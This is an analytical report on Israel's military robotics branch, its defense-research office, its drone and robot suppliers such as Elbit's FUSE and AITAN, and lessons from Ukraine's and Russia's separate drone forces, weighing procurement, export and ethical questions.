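The IDF handles most of the early and late steps, and the Administration handles most of those in between. Their work overlaps at the field trial. If 18 of 20 drones return from a clean concrete corridor but only 11 of 20 return from a dusty tunnel, the engineers have shown that the idea works, but a battalion using the drones in such tunnels would lose nearly half of them. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand on what counts as passing. An IDF officer has complained that some robots work in civilian conditions but fail on the battlefield, which suggests that the field trial deserves extra time.

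A project can also stall between a successful trial and a large order, a gap that Americans in the defense business call the "valley of death". DDR&D's *Headquarter branches* describes a department that handles spending from the research budget and a unit responsible for DDR&D's contracts. The ministry has a separate Defense Procurement Directorate and a Budget Department. A drone could pass its trial but never reach the troops because nobody had set aside the money to buy it in quantity.

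Israel has some links between the buyers and users of military equipment. The head of the Budget Department, Brig. Gen. Nir Weingold, is also the chief of staff's economic adviser, so he works for both. DDR&D also buys equipment, and Rozouvan reported that it signed the contracts with Elbit in December 2024 to supply the IDF with drones. The Administration might therefore place some orders itself, although its founding statement does not mention purchasing.

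In The Jerusalem Post's *MAFAT innovation chief reveals Israel's defense shift since October 7th*, Col. Yishai Cohen, a senior DDR&D official, said that after the attack of 7 October 2023 his organization sent software updates to weapons at the front within days and placed purchase orders for new capabilities within weeks. But he also said that some capabilities Israel used against Iran, including long-range drone strikes, had been in development for two decades.

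The two timescales are consistent. Updating software on a weapon that soldiers already have is quick, as is ordering a product that a company already makes, but inventing a new kind of aircraft is slow. Cohen's "weeks" also cover only the time until an order, not the time until delivery.

Baram wants the faster procurement path to become the norm. He said on 2 December that the ministry was shortening procurement because "bureaucracy that slows down the battlefield is a security risk", according to Israel National News' *Defense chief* (2026). This is a good argument for cutting unnecessary signatures but a poor one for cutting tests in dusty tunnels, since a few extra weeks of testing could save a battalion from relying on drones that don't come back.

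### Announcements, orders and deliveries

Yaron Sarig, the Administration's head, said in his "first robotics war" speech of December 2025 that the office had worked with the IDF to speed up developments from startups, established contractors and research institutions, with the goal of bringing them into operations, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense. He did not name a system that the office had delivered. The ministry did not give the Administration's budget or staff numbers in the founding statement or in its account of the speech.

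Several larger claims about Israeli military technology could easily pass for the Administration's achievements:

| Date | Claim | What it measures | Is it the Administration's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By October 2024 | AI added to 30% of IDF systems | A former official's estimate | No, the office had not opened |
| December 2024 | About $40 million in contracts with Elbit | Orders | No, DDR&D signed them before the office opened |
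| December 2025 | Tens of thousands of autonomous systems deployed | Equipment in use | Some of it, perhaps |
| January to June 2026 | About $330 million in orders to defense startups | Orders across the ministry | An unknown share |
| November 2026 | Israel and the United States tested 20 systems against drones | A trial | Unknown |

Golan Malca, a former DDR&D official who now works for the software company TSG, gave the 30% figure in The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-MAFAT official*. The figure, if right, describes the first year of the war, before the Administration existed. DDR&D had also learned to work with startups by then. In December 2024 Gold said it had created a "methodology" for bringing a startup into active operations, CTech reported. The Administration inherited that experience, so later successes with startups do not show what the new office added.

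Sarig's figure of tens of thousands of deployed systems also covers more than his office's work. He credited the deployments to "our entire defense ecosystem", which would include the IDF, the companies and the rest of the ministry. Some of the machines, such as the Panda bulldozers, were in use before his office opened.

The $330 million is the best evidence of recent activity. It was double the amount in the same period of 2025, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Director General Meets Leading Defense-Tech and Startup CEOs on Strategy* (2026). But the figure covers every kind of defense startup, including companies with no connection to robots, and the ministry did not say how much equipment had arrived.

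The ministry was also short of cash. In September 2026 CTech reported that Israel owed its three largest defense companies more than $5 billion, while the ministry was asking for another $8.3 billion for the year. At the pace of the first half of 2026, orders to startups would total about $660 million a year, or 8% of that request. The Administration's projects are probably too small to cause the shortage, but it could still harm them. A startup is less able than a large company to wait months for payment, and may run out of money before it finishes the drones.

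Cohen gave a more modest account of progress than Sarig. In July 2026, more than eighteen months after the Administration opened, he said that AI had proved useful in analyzing intelligence, but that the real leap would come when robots could take over the most dangerous ground missions, such as clearing buildings and villages door by door. His view is easier to believe because it doesn't flatter his own organization. It is also compatible with the IDF often sending robots ahead of soldiers, since a robot can look into a room without being able to replace the squad that searches it.

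A list of the Administration's projects would be much more informative than any of these totals, particularly if it gave the dates when each one started, passed a field trial and reached a combat unit. It would also have to include the projects that failed, because a research office that never has a failure is probably funding ideas that companies would have developed anyway.

### One military customer for the Administration

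Zamir spoke about the IDF's new bodies on 2 December 2026 at a conference that DDR&D helped to run, but the Jerusalem Post's account of the speech includes no explanation of how the branch and the Administration will share the work. The rest of this comparison is therefore inference from their mandates.

The branch would probably be most useful as a single customer. Otherwise, the infantry, navy and air force might each write their own requirements for small machines that can navigate without satellite signals, and the Administration would have to fund three projects or choose among them. The branch could ask for one navigation program for all the machines, with different sensors for land, sea and air. A company would then bid for one order of, say, 600 copies instead of three orders of 200, which should lower the price.

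The branch could also remain responsible for products after delivery. Hezbollah's switch to cable-guided drones made Israel's jammers much less useful, and Israeli robots will face similar changes in enemy tactics. If a robot stops working in one battalion, that battalion might assume the robot is broken, whereas the branch could warn the other battalions and ask the Administration for a fix.

When one branch buys for the whole military, a mistake can also affect every unit. If the branch requires the infantry and the navy to use the same drone, it might need so much protection from salt water that a soldier can't carry it in a backpack. Separate buyers waste money, but one of them may find a better machine that the others can copy. Soldiers in Gaza bought some of their first drones themselves, before the army had a system for supplying them. The branch could preserve some of this freedom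 by letting units buy a few machines for experiments without its approval.

The branch and the Administration are most likely to duplicate each other's work in choosing and testing technologies. A startup with a new robot might show it to the Administration, the branch and the Multidimensional Unit, and get three different answers. The two bodies would also compete with each other and with Bina, the IDF's AI division, for scarce AI engineers.

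Dividing the work by time would avoid some of this. The branch could handle equipment that might reach soldiers within a year or so, and the Administration could work on technology for five or ten years ahead. Maj. Gen. Hedi Silberman, the IDF's head of planning, told the same conference that the military had to prepare for the future without pretending to know exactly what it would look like, according to Ben Kimon. A research office can handle that uncertainty by funding several competing ideas. The branch can't pursue as many options, because it can't train every battalion on several different robots.

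A high rank would help the branch's commander in disputes with the Administration. In November 2026, Globes called the branch a *zroa*, the highest level it could have. Zamir could settle a dispute between the branch and the navy by giving an order, but he gave up his authority over the Administration when he left the ministry. The Administration now answers to Baram through DDR&D, so if Zamir and Baram disagree about a robot, the minister of defense decides.

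## Defense companies and startups

Israel's three largest arms makers supply machines that the IDF has used since October 2023. Elbit Systems makes the Hermes drones, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the kit that turns a D9 bulldozer into a robot, and Rafael makes the Maoz loitering munition. The state owns IAI and Rafael, while Elbit is publicly traded in New York and Tel Aviv. Smaller companies make many of the other robots, such as Robotican's Rooster, a caged drone that searches tunnels.

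### How the money moves

The Defense Ministry can order a finished product or pay a company to develop a new one, and the choice affects who controls the technology. When the ministry funds the research, it usually gets rights to the results, which it may share with the company's competitors. The state usually collects royalties if the company later exports the product. When a company develops a product with its own money, it normally keeps the main rights.

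Elbit pays for most of its own research. It spent about $600 million on research and development in 2025, and customers and government grants covered about 14% of that.

The ministry's orders from Elbit in December 2024, worth about $40 million, came out of a joint project. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Purchases Advanced Drones and Autonomous Systems from Elbit Systems* (2024), DDR&D, the IDF's ground forces and Elbit had developed the systems together. The ministry ordered:

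- drones that gather intelligence, in "Seek & Strike" swarms or with intelligence platoons
- drones that let combat troops watch an area and attack targets in it
- very small attack drones for use in cities
- communications equipment for unmanned systems

Janes thought the order probably included small drones that use Legion-X, Elbit's software for directing groups of machines. Zamir signed the contracts when he was the ministry's director general, and he now commands the soldiers who use the equipment.

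The number of drones the IDF got is hard to infer from the total, because Elbit's small drones cost anywhere from $2,000 to hundreds of thousands of dollars each, according to The Jerusalem Post. $40 million would buy 20,000 drones at $2,000 each, or 200 at $200,000. The order was small by the ministry's standards. In 2025 it gave Elbit two contracts for air-launched munitions worth about $260 million.

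The ministry often pays late. By November 2026 the state owed the defense industry 17 billion shekels, according to Ynet, and the ministry had agreed to pay Elbit tens of millions of dollars in compensation for the delays. Elbit can afford to wait, since it generated $276 million in free cash flow in the third quarter. A startup with $30 million in the bank and costs of $3 million a month would run out of money after ten months without being paid.

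### Elbit's FUSE

On 9 September 2026, the day after Zamir's speech in Haifa, Elbit presented a range of drones, ground robots and control software from a unit called FUSE. The unit had existed since at least 27 May, when it completed the purchase of another company, according to Aviation & Defence Universe (2026), although SecurityLab reported that Elbit had launched it at almost the same time as Zamir's announcement. Elbit almost certainly planned the product launch and factory tour before the speech, though Zamir had been talking about a robotics corps since June.

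FUSE belongs to Elbit's C4I & Cyber division, which makes communications, command and cyber systems. The Jerusalem Post reported that Elbit formed it from at least four earlier units, but did not name them. FUSE has 160 employees, about 110 of them at the main site. Reporters who toured the site saw technicians fitting cameras and wings, dozens of finished machines on shelves, and rooms that simulate strong winds.

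Besides new machines, Elbit's FUSE offers kits that make existing vehicles autonomous, so an army would not have to replace its fleet, according to CTech. This could suit the IDF, which has thousands of old M113 carriers in storage. Another product is an "armored wingman", a robot or drone that works beside a crewed tank or launches from it. This is close to Zamir's idea of mixed units.

Elbit officials told The Jerusalem Post that an army might need fewer people if it used swarms of unmanned systems to defend a border, but that an attack could require more, depending on the mission. For example, more people would have to study a target if many civilians were nearby. Elbit has a commercial interest in promising that fewer soldiers would be needed, which makes its caution more credible. Any need for more people would be difficult for the Israeli military, which is short of combat troops.

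### Blue White Robotics and a Canadian submarine maker

In May, FUSE bought Blue White Robotics, also known as Bluewhite, which was founded in Tel Aviv in 2017. Elbit Systems reported that FUSE had acquired all of Bluewhite's shares. Bluewhite's two main products are Pathfinder, a kit that converts an ordinary vehicle to drive itself off-road, and Compass, software for managing a fleet of such vehicles over the internet.

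Neither Elbit nor Bluewhite disclosed the price of the acquisition. CTech's *Elbit acquires Bluewhite as it deepens push into AI robotics* notes that Elbit, which was worth around $40 billion, did not file an official report on the deal. This suggests the price was small for Elbit. Even $100 million would have been only 0.25% of its value.

SecurityLab believes the purchase filled a gap in FUSE's ground robots. This is plausible, because the same Elbit division had sold its shares in Robo-Team, the company behind the MTGR tunnel robot, in 2025, shortly before the purchase. Bluewhite may have appealed to Elbit more because its kit works on many makers' vehicles, while a robot like the MTGR is a single machine.

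In October Elbit also bought International Submarine Engineering, a Canadian company that has worked on underwater robots for more than 50 years. CTech's *Elbit expands into underwater autonomy with acquisition of Canadian robotics company* (2026) lists surveillance, mine clearance and submarine hunting among the uses of the Canadian company's technology. Elbit already made the Seagull, a 12-meter unmanned boat that can patrol for up to four days. Eyal Dahan, the head of FUSE, has said the unit is also working on swarms at sea, but there is no public date for them. If the branch takes on the navy's robots, as Zamir implied in his speech, Elbit will be able to offer it machines for land, air and sea.

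### Checking FUSE's numbers

Elbit and the press have made several large claims about FUSE's record. They are harder to check than they look.

| Claim | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million flight hours | Elbit's own count | The share flown in combat |
| More than 100,000 hours of autonomous ground operation | Bluewhite's earlier count of the same size | The share from farms |
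| Thousands of drones and hundreds of ground vehicles delivered | Elbit's own count | The number that went to each army |
| Customers in Israel, the United States and Europe | The Israeli order of 2024 and a US Army contract | The size of most orders |
| Contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars | SecurityLab, which names no source | A total from Elbit |

The ground hours are the weakest of these as evidence of military experience. In May, Elbit said that Bluewhite's products had run autonomously for more than 100,000 hours on "agricultural and defense platforms". In its September release, Elbit credited FUSE's portfolio with more than 100,000 hours on the ground. These are probably mostly the same hours, though Elbit has not confirmed it. Farm work exposes a driverless vehicle to mud, dust and uneven ground, but not to buried bombs or radio jamming, so 100,000 hours of it would show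 that the vehicle is reliable but not that it can survive a war.

The million flight hours are also hard to interpret. If FUSE had delivered 5,000 drones, each would have flown 200 hours on average. An attack drone that explodes on its first mission flies for a tiny fraction of that time, so surveillance drones must account for most of the total.

SecurityLab's figure of several hundred million dollars in contracts is possible but needs better support. Elbit had about $2.29 billion in revenue in the second quarter and just over 21,000 employees, an annual rate of roughly $435,000 per employee. At that rate, FUSE's 160 people would bring in about $70 million a year, so the contracts would amount to several years of work unless other parts of Elbit build many of the machines. The large contracts Elbit highlighted for 2025 were mainly for munitions, tank upgrades and aircraft protection, and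 none was specifically for small drones or ground robots.

The US Army hired Mistral Inc., a defense contractor unrelated to the French AI company, to supply small units with Elbit's THOR, a drone that fits in a backpack. FUSE will build the drones with Mistral, and an American subsidiary of Elbit will help train the soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### The startups

The ministry's orders to defense startups, about $330 million in the first half of 2026, are still small compared with the sales of a large company like Elbit. Elbit sold roughly $830 million of goods and services in Israel in the third quarter. At that pace, its sales there over six months would be about five times the startups' orders. Orders and sales are different measures, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

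Elbit has nevertheless told investors that it might have to cut its prices or lose market share to the startups, because they can raise venture capital, face lighter legal requirements and sometimes benefit from procurement policy. This suggests that the ministry has more choice than it used to. It does not show that startups usually beat the large contractors, since companies list many risks that never materialize.

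Two former officers of Unit 8200 founded AITAN, a startup with close ties to the IDF. Its software runs on board drones and robots and can direct machines from different makers together. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company has announced a $41 million funding round, co-led by the investment firms Deep33 and Dell Technologies Capital.

The funding shows that investors expect AITAN to grow, but it does not show how well the company's software works. AITAN's main evidence of performance is still its count of 500,000 operational hours, which does not show how many robots each soldier directed.

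There is better evidence that Robotican's drones are used, but less evidence of scale. Special units evidently found its Rooster drone worth carrying into Gaza's tunnels. But the company's battery life figures do not show how often a Rooster makes it back out of a tunnel, which a battalion choosing between drones would want to know.

SpearUAV, based in Tel Aviv, competes with FUSE in loitering munitions. Two days before FUSE's presentation, SpearUAV announced that it had close to 1,000 Viper 300 munitions ready to deliver to customers worldwide, according to The Jerusalem Post. The newspaper says FUSE concentrates on longer missions than SpearUAV does. A stock of that size shows that SpearUAV can manufacture in quantity, which many startups cannot, but it doesn't show how well the munition performs in combat.

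Bluewhite instead sold itself to Elbit. Such a sale can help a small company that has a working product but lacks the factories and cash to fill a military order. However, the ministry loses an independent supplier. If large contractors keep buying successful startups, the branch could end up with only a few large companies to choose from, even though orders to startups are now growing.

### From the front to the export market

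Combat helps companies improve their products. If soldiers report that a small drone drifts in the gusts between tall buildings, FUSE's engineers could reproduce the gusts in a wind room, change the software and send out a new version. If that version holds steady in the next battle, the company can market the drone to foreign armies as proven in combat. Dahan told reporters that FUSE had updated one of its drones four times in three years.

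In November AITAN made Brig. Gen. (res.) Shuki Ribak, who had planned operations in Gaza, president of its Israeli business. He will oversee the introduction of its weapons into combat units and help decide what the company develops next.

The ministry also benefits from exports. Royalties on products it helped develop bring money back to the state, and larger production runs can make each machine cheaper for the IDF. In the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Signs $260M Contract with Elbit Systems*, a speaker, very probably an Elbit executive, predicted that the new munitions would "attract interest from armies around the world". The company was therefore presenting them to foreign buyers while announcing the sale to Israel.

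Elbit uses its wartime record in its marketing. Globes' *Elbit Systems reports $25b orders backlog* (2025) quotes a company statement that refers to its "tested and proven systems" and mentions Europe as a major market. By November 2026, Elbit had $33 billion in unfilled orders, 74% of them from outside Israel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Elbit Systems sees opportunity in end of US military aid*.

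Bezalel Machlis, Elbit's chief executive, said in the same report that "most of our growth is coming from abroad", but the latest quarter's figures do not support this. The table combines The Jerusalem Post's revenue figures with the Israeli share of sales that Ynet reported.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | $1.92 billion | $2.25 billion | $330 million |
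| Sales in Israel | About $630 million (33%) | About $830 million (37%) | About $200 million |
| Sales abroad | About $1.29 billion (67%) | About $1.42 billion (63%) | About $130 million |

Israel accounted for about 60% of the growth. Its share of Elbit's sales was 19% in 2023, so the war has made the company much more dependent on the ministry. Machlis could still be right about the coming years, because most of the unfilled orders come from abroad.

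It is also unclear how much of the growth came from robots. Ynet attributes it mainly to the IDF's purchases of ammunition and drones. But sales in Elbit's aerospace division, which includes its larger drones, rose only 4%. Neither report gives a separate figure for FUSE's smaller drones, which are in a different division. Ammunition therefore probably accounts for more of the growth than drones do.

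### What "combat-proven" means

A combat record is useful evidence because it shows how a machine performs when soldiers are tired, the weather is bad and the enemy is trying to destroy it. No company demonstration can reproduce all of these conditions, so a foreign army would be sensible to prefer a drone with two years of use in Gaza to one that has flown only at a test range.

But a company could use the phrase for a drone that succeeded on nine missions out of ten or for one that succeeded on two, since both have been in combat. Hamas also had far less equipment for jamming drones than a large state does, so a good record in Gaza is weak evidence of how a drone would perform against a better-equipped army. Buyers would learn more from the number of missions, losses and failures, but Elbit and AITAN have published only hours and deliveries.

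The moral objection is that companies profit from weapons their customers have tested on people in Gaza and Lebanon, including civilians. Rights groups and researchers have documented much of the harm. For example, the Costs of War study of wounded children in Gaza describes Elbit's Bird of Prey, although it could not establish which drone model, if any, shot a particular child. A responsible buyer should want a sales presentation to include the civilians a drone may have hurt in Gaza as well as the hours it flew there.

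Elbit officials told The Jerusalem Post that people must stay involved to approve targets and reduce harm to civilians. They also said that the machines' sensors could help distinguish fighters from civilians. Ribak said of AITAN's technology that "the human still makes the decision".

This addresses the fear of machines that kill on their own, but not the complaint about Gaza. The soldiers who told +972 Magazine about dropping grenades on civilians were describing drones that people flew by hand. A human was in the loop each time, and the harm came from what commanders allowed and operators chose to do. The companies could respond that the army is responsible for this, not them. That is a reasonable defense for a company that sold a drone and later learned how soldiers had used it, but a weaker one for a company that works closely with combat units and uses the results to improve its next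 model.

Elbit has lost some business because of the criticism. Some countries have been reluctant to buy from Israeli companies since October 2023, and some trade shows have excluded them. But other countries have bought more, and Elbit's third-quarter sales grew by 5% in Europe and about 10% in the United States. They might have grown faster without the controversy.

### Officers who join the companies

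Ribak and Golan Malca are among several people who have moved from Israel's defense establishment into companies that sell to it. Malca went from DDR&D to TSG. Ribak helped plan the 2025 offensive Gideon's Chariots II, in which he says robots or drones met the enemy before the troops did.

People also move between the military and the companies because of reserve duty. By March 2026 the military had called up about 8% of Elbit's employees in Israel. An engineer who spends two months with a combat unit may come back knowing why soldiers dislike a certain control screen, but long absences can delay Elbit's projects.

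Ribak told The Jerusalem Post that the IDF "was not ready for the last war". Officers like him know what soldiers need, so a company that hires them is less likely to build a robot that works in an office park but fails in rubble.

An officer who hopes to join a company has a conflict of interest and might favor that company when writing a requirement, perhaps without noticing. Former officers can also reach old colleagues more easily than a rival startup can, and those colleagues may trust their judgment too much. Nothing in the public record suggests that Ribak or Malca did anything improper. But the branch could make the problem worse by concentrating decisions about robots in a small group of officers, whom companies would be very keen to hire. The branch could reduce the risk by assigning a product's field trials to people with no role in choosing it, and by making officers wait before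 they join a company whose products they helped to select.

### Foreign parts and American money

A drone assembled in Israel can need a foreign processor, camera or motor. Elbit gets certain components from only a few suppliers, and in some cases from just one. The war made supplies harder to get because demand for electronics and explosives rose worldwide, some countries restricted exports to Israel, and the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked ships in the Red Sea. Elbit has responded by keeping larger stocks. In 2024 the ministry announced a "Blue and White" strategy, named after the colors of Israel's flag, to make more weapons and critical components at home.

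Larger stockpiles help with a delay of several months but not with a ban lasting years. Cheap drones are probably the most exposed to supply cuts. If the branch relied on models like the Chinese-made Autels that soldiers flew in Gaza, it could lose its supply of new aircraft, spare parts and software updates at once.

American technology carries a different risk, because companies need US government permission to export much of it. American funding is now uncertain as well. In November 2026 President Donald Trump said that he and Netanyahu had agreed to end the $3.8 billion a year in military aid to Israel after 2026, although the current agreement runs until September 2028. Machlis expects this to help Elbit, since Israel could make some of the guided munitions it now buys from the United States.

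He may be right about Elbit, but losing the aid could have the opposite effect on the branch. Israel has to spend most of the aid in the United States, on items such as fighter jets, tankers and helicopters. Without the aid, the ministry would need to pay for those aircraft from the same budget that buys Israeli robots. If the ministry kept all its aircraft orders, it would have less money for everything else.

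### Relying on one company

The branch could also become too dependent on a single Israeli supplier. Suppose it buys 3,000 drones and robots from five companies and runs them all with one company's control software. The five companies could still compete to sell it new machines, but each would first have to make its machines work with that software. The software company could charge them for access, favor its own machines or raise its price when the contract ends. Replacing the software would mean retraining every operator and retesting all 3,000 machines.

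Elbit's Dominion-X and AITAN's software are both meant to hold this central position. Elbit calls its approach to robots an open architecture, and AITAN emphasizes that its software works with other makers' machines. Both promises are useful, but either company could change its policy. The branch would be safer if the ministry owned the rules for how machines and control stations exchange messages, so that any company could build to them. The ministry's rights in research it funds could help, but they would not cover software a company developed entirely with its own money.

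The government already wants more control over Elbit. Since 2021 the ministry has been working to designate the company a "defense entity", which would probably require it to keep its headquarters and essential production lines in Israel. Talks between the ministry and Elbit had reached their final stage by early 2026, but the orders were not yet in force. The orders would protect the IDF against a foreign buyer moving Elbit's factories abroad, but they would not lower Elbit's prices. They might also strengthen the company's position, because the government could hardly let Elbit fail after declaring it essential.

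## What separate drone forces in Ukraine and Russia show

An army can put its drones and robots in a separate branch or spread them among the infantry, artillery and other units that use them. Ukraine formed a separate branch in 2024 and Russia announced its own in 2025, so their experience is the best evidence of how such a branch works in war. Both countries also kept many drones in ordinary units, so each combines the two designs.

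### Arguments for and against a branch

A separate branch has its own budget and can order standard equipment for all drone crews. Russian crews had no such branch for years. In The Insider's *Russian UAV operators less likely to be reassigned to assault units* (2025), the drone developer Sergey Tovkach said that crews made warheads by adapting mines or packing pipes with plastic explosive and ball bearings, while the air force had unused rockets with excellent warheads. He said Russia could not mass-produce warheads for drones because no drone branch officially existed.

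A branch can also give operators a career. An infantry commander who is short of riflemen may send a drone pilot on an assault, and the army loses months of training if the pilot dies. The defense analyst Ian Matveev told The Insider that Russia's new branch would make such assignments less likely. A branch could also spread lessons faster. If one crew finds a radio frequency that the enemy isn't jamming, the branch can tell all its other crews that night, while separate brigades might each have to discover it.

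The main argument against a branch is its distance from the fighting. If a platoon under fire wants to see behind a wall and its battalion owns a drone, the battalion commander can order a flight at once. If the branch owns the drone, the request may have to go up one chain of command and down another. Matveev raised the same problem in Russia, where infantry that had run its own drones might now have to rely on a branch. He called coordination between Russian services "notoriously poor". Before Russia formed its branch, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* warned that centralization could slow innovation.

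A branch can also duplicate work. Brigades will still want some drones of their own, so the army may pay for two sets of instructors, workshops and warehouses. The existing services also have a reason to resist, because the branch's people and money may have to come from them.

### Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

A presidential decree created Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces in February 2024, and the branch began work that June. It covers aerial, naval and ground systems. Kyiv Independent's *Commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces replaced* describes its job as creating drone units, expanding training, increasing drone production and pushing innovation. Besides building forces, the branch has carried out hundreds of operations deep inside Russia.

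Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces began without the country's best drone units, which belonged to the Ground Forces, the National Guard and the Security Service, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine unites Unmanned Systems Forces with top 'Drone Line' units*. In February 2025 Ukraine grouped five leading units in a project called the Drone Line. Their task was to destroy anything that moved in a strip 10 to 15 km deep, according to the Polish think tank OSW (2025). That June, President Volodymyr Zelensky gave command of the branch to Maj. Robert Brovdi, a former grain trader who had led one of the five units, Magyar's Birds.

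Magyar's Birds and K-2, another leading unit, had completed their move from the Ground Forces by September 2025 (Protz, 2025, *Two top Ukrainian drone units complete transfer from Ground Forces*). A month later, ArmyInform's *From regiments to brigades* (2025) reported plans to more than double the branch's numbers. By June 2026 the branch had 2.5% of Ukraine's military personnel, or about 22,500 people if the military numbers roughly 900,000.

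Nearly all the figures for the branch's results come from Brovdi or other Ukrainian officials. The table draws on five sources from 2026: Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians*, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian*, Mukhina's *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*, Ukrinform's *У Сухопутних військах ЗСУ створили Дронові сили* and Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*.

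| Claim | Whose drones | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 102,000 Russians killed or wounded in the year to June 2026 | The branch's | The branch |
| One-third of Russian losses in the same year | The branch's | Brovdi |
| 2,699 Russian infantry killed or wounded from 1 to 5 October 2026 | The branch's | The branch, from losses verified in Delta, a military data system |
| Up to 80% of hits on enemy soldiers | Probably all drones | The Ground Forces |
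| 95% of battlefield strikes | All drones | Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister |

Checking losses in Delta is better than relying on a commander's estimate, but Delta belongs to the military making the claim. If the counts are right, the branch's rate rose from about 280 casualties a day in the year to June to about 540 in early October.

The shares in the table don't all measure the same thing, so this comparison is rough. If drones cause 80% of Russian casualties and the branch causes a third, other Ukrainian drone units cause about 47%. Those units therefore probably cause more casualties in total, though the branch causes far more per person.

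If 2.5% of the personnel inflict a third of the losses, they inflict about 13 times their proportional share. But many soldiers in any army are cooks, drivers or medics who never attack anyone, and the branch absorbed units that were already among the country's best. Magyar's Birds would have hit many targets if it had stayed in the Ground Forces. Hits per crew before and after the transfer, along with the number of drones each crew received, would be better evidence of whether the branch helped.

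Brovdi also told Reuters that killing one Russian soldier cost the branch $918 on average, RBC-Ukraine reported. Even if that cost applied to all 102,000 casualties, the total would be $94 million, or about $4,200 for each member of the branch. That is probably too little to cover their pay, so his figure may include little more than the drones and their explosives.

Ukraine's drone branch can run its own campaigns. Since late June 2026, Brovdi's forces have attacked bridges, oil depots and air defenses in Crimea to make it useless to the Russian military. An infantry brigade would be unlikely to plan such a campaign, since its commander has a section of the front to hold. Brovdi said his forces had only 14% of the equipment they needed for the full campaign, and blamed slow payments from allies (Arhirova 2026, *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*). Arhirova could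 not verify some of his claims about the results.

### Who controls Ukraine's drones

The branch's units often support the Ground Forces, but they usually don't answer to the army corps commanders responsible for their part of the front. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026), this can cause friction and poor coordination. For example, a corps commander preparing a counterattack might want every drone to watch one road, while the branch's crews have orders to hunt artillery 12 km away.

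Ukrainians have also argued about what drones should attack. Ryan O'Leary, a former company commander, criticized the military leadership for concentrating on enemy infantry and neglecting targets farther back, according to Gusev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*. Brovdi replied that the problem was a lack of resources. The dispute matters to anyone designing a drone branch because infantry casualties are easy to count and publish, and a branch judged by them could neglect supply trucks and radio antennas.

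A branch doesn't guarantee a common plan, either. In November 2025, seventeen months after Ukraine's branch began work, Bob Tollast argued in RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors* that Kyiv still had to develop a clear, centralized battle plan. He said Ukraine's small, semi-autonomous units had been very effective when Russia had no advanced drone operation of its own.

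### Drones in every battalion

On 6 October 2026 Ukraine's Ground Forces presented their own "Drone Forces", which they say are not a new branch. Each battalion has a drone company, each brigade a drone battalion and each corps a drone regiment, according to the Ukrainian news site Focus. A battalion commander can therefore use drones without asking the Unmanned Systems Forces.

The Ground Forces say drones and robots now handle up to 90% of supply deliveries at the front and half of the evacuations of wounded soldiers under fire. These jobs suit the distributed model well because the battalion is the first to find out where supplies are needed, such as which trench has run out of water.

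Distributing drones across many units hasn't removed the need for a headquarters. Andrii Ostapenko, Brovdi's counterpart in the Ground Forces, heads a directorate for unmanned systems. He told Ukrinform that every successful strike depends on a whole team, including the people who train the pilot, plan the mission and supply the equipment. The Ground Forces have centralized some of this work while leaving the crews in ordinary units.

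The US Army has also preferred to spread drones through existing units. In 2024 a House committee proposed a separate Drone Corps for the Army, which the Army opposed. The following year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a goal of giving every Army squad small attack drones. The contract for Elbit's backpack-sized THOR drone, intended for small units, fits the same approach. But the Army has not tested this approach in a war like Ukraine's, so its choice is weaker evidence than the experience of Ukraine's battalions.

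### Russia's branch

Russia's defense minister, Andrei Belousov, announced a plan for a drone branch in December 2024. Its deputy commander said in November 2025 that it officially existed, although Russia has not published a founding decree. Col. Gen. Denis Lyamin has commanded it since 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026). Ukraine's drone commander, Brovdi, was still a major in August 2026, which suggests that a president's support can make up for a low rank.

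Russia has created a central drone branch but left most drones with the commanders who use them. Its aim was almost certainly to centralize control, absorb improvised wartime units and standardize tactics, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*. The reform should produce around 190 battalions, most of them drone units inside the ground forces, airborne forces and naval infantry. Militarnyi lists the chain of command for eight drone brigades. Six belong to a military district or the airborne forces, and two are in the supreme commander's reserve.

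Most estimates of the Russian branch's size come from Ukraine, Russia's enemy. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put Russia's drone forces at 101,000 people in April 2026 and said Moscow planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year (Balachuk, 2026, *Russia plans to increase its unmanned systems forces to 165,000 personnel*). Brovdi counted 114,000 by early May (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026, *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops*). His count included everyone assigned to drone tasks, some of whom may not belong to the branch.

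There is some Russian evidence for the plan. IStories' *Russia Aims to Recruit 80,000 Contract Soldiers for Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) cites military documents that set a target of 78,800 recruits in 2026. Militarnyi's *Rapid Expansion Brings Systemic Problems to Russia’s Rubikon Center* puts the force at 87,000 at the end of 2025. The two figures add up to 165,800, almost exactly Syrskyi's number, though Ukrainian officials may have used the same documents.

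It is less clear whether Russia is meeting the target. Brovdi's figures imply that the force was growing by about 7,000 people a month, which would be enough. But Militarnyi reports that Russia has chronically missed its monthly recruitment goals. Both could be true if Russia filled the gap with soldiers from other units.

Russia does not appear to have published a figure for the branch's share of Ukrainian losses, so its results can't be compared directly with Brovdi's claims.

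### The Rubicon center

The Russian Defense Ministry founded Rubicon, a drone center, in August 2024, about two years before Israel announced its branch. Rubicon combines research, purchasing, training and combat units, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). The ministry paid Rubicon's specialists like special forces and let it take the best crews from units at the front.

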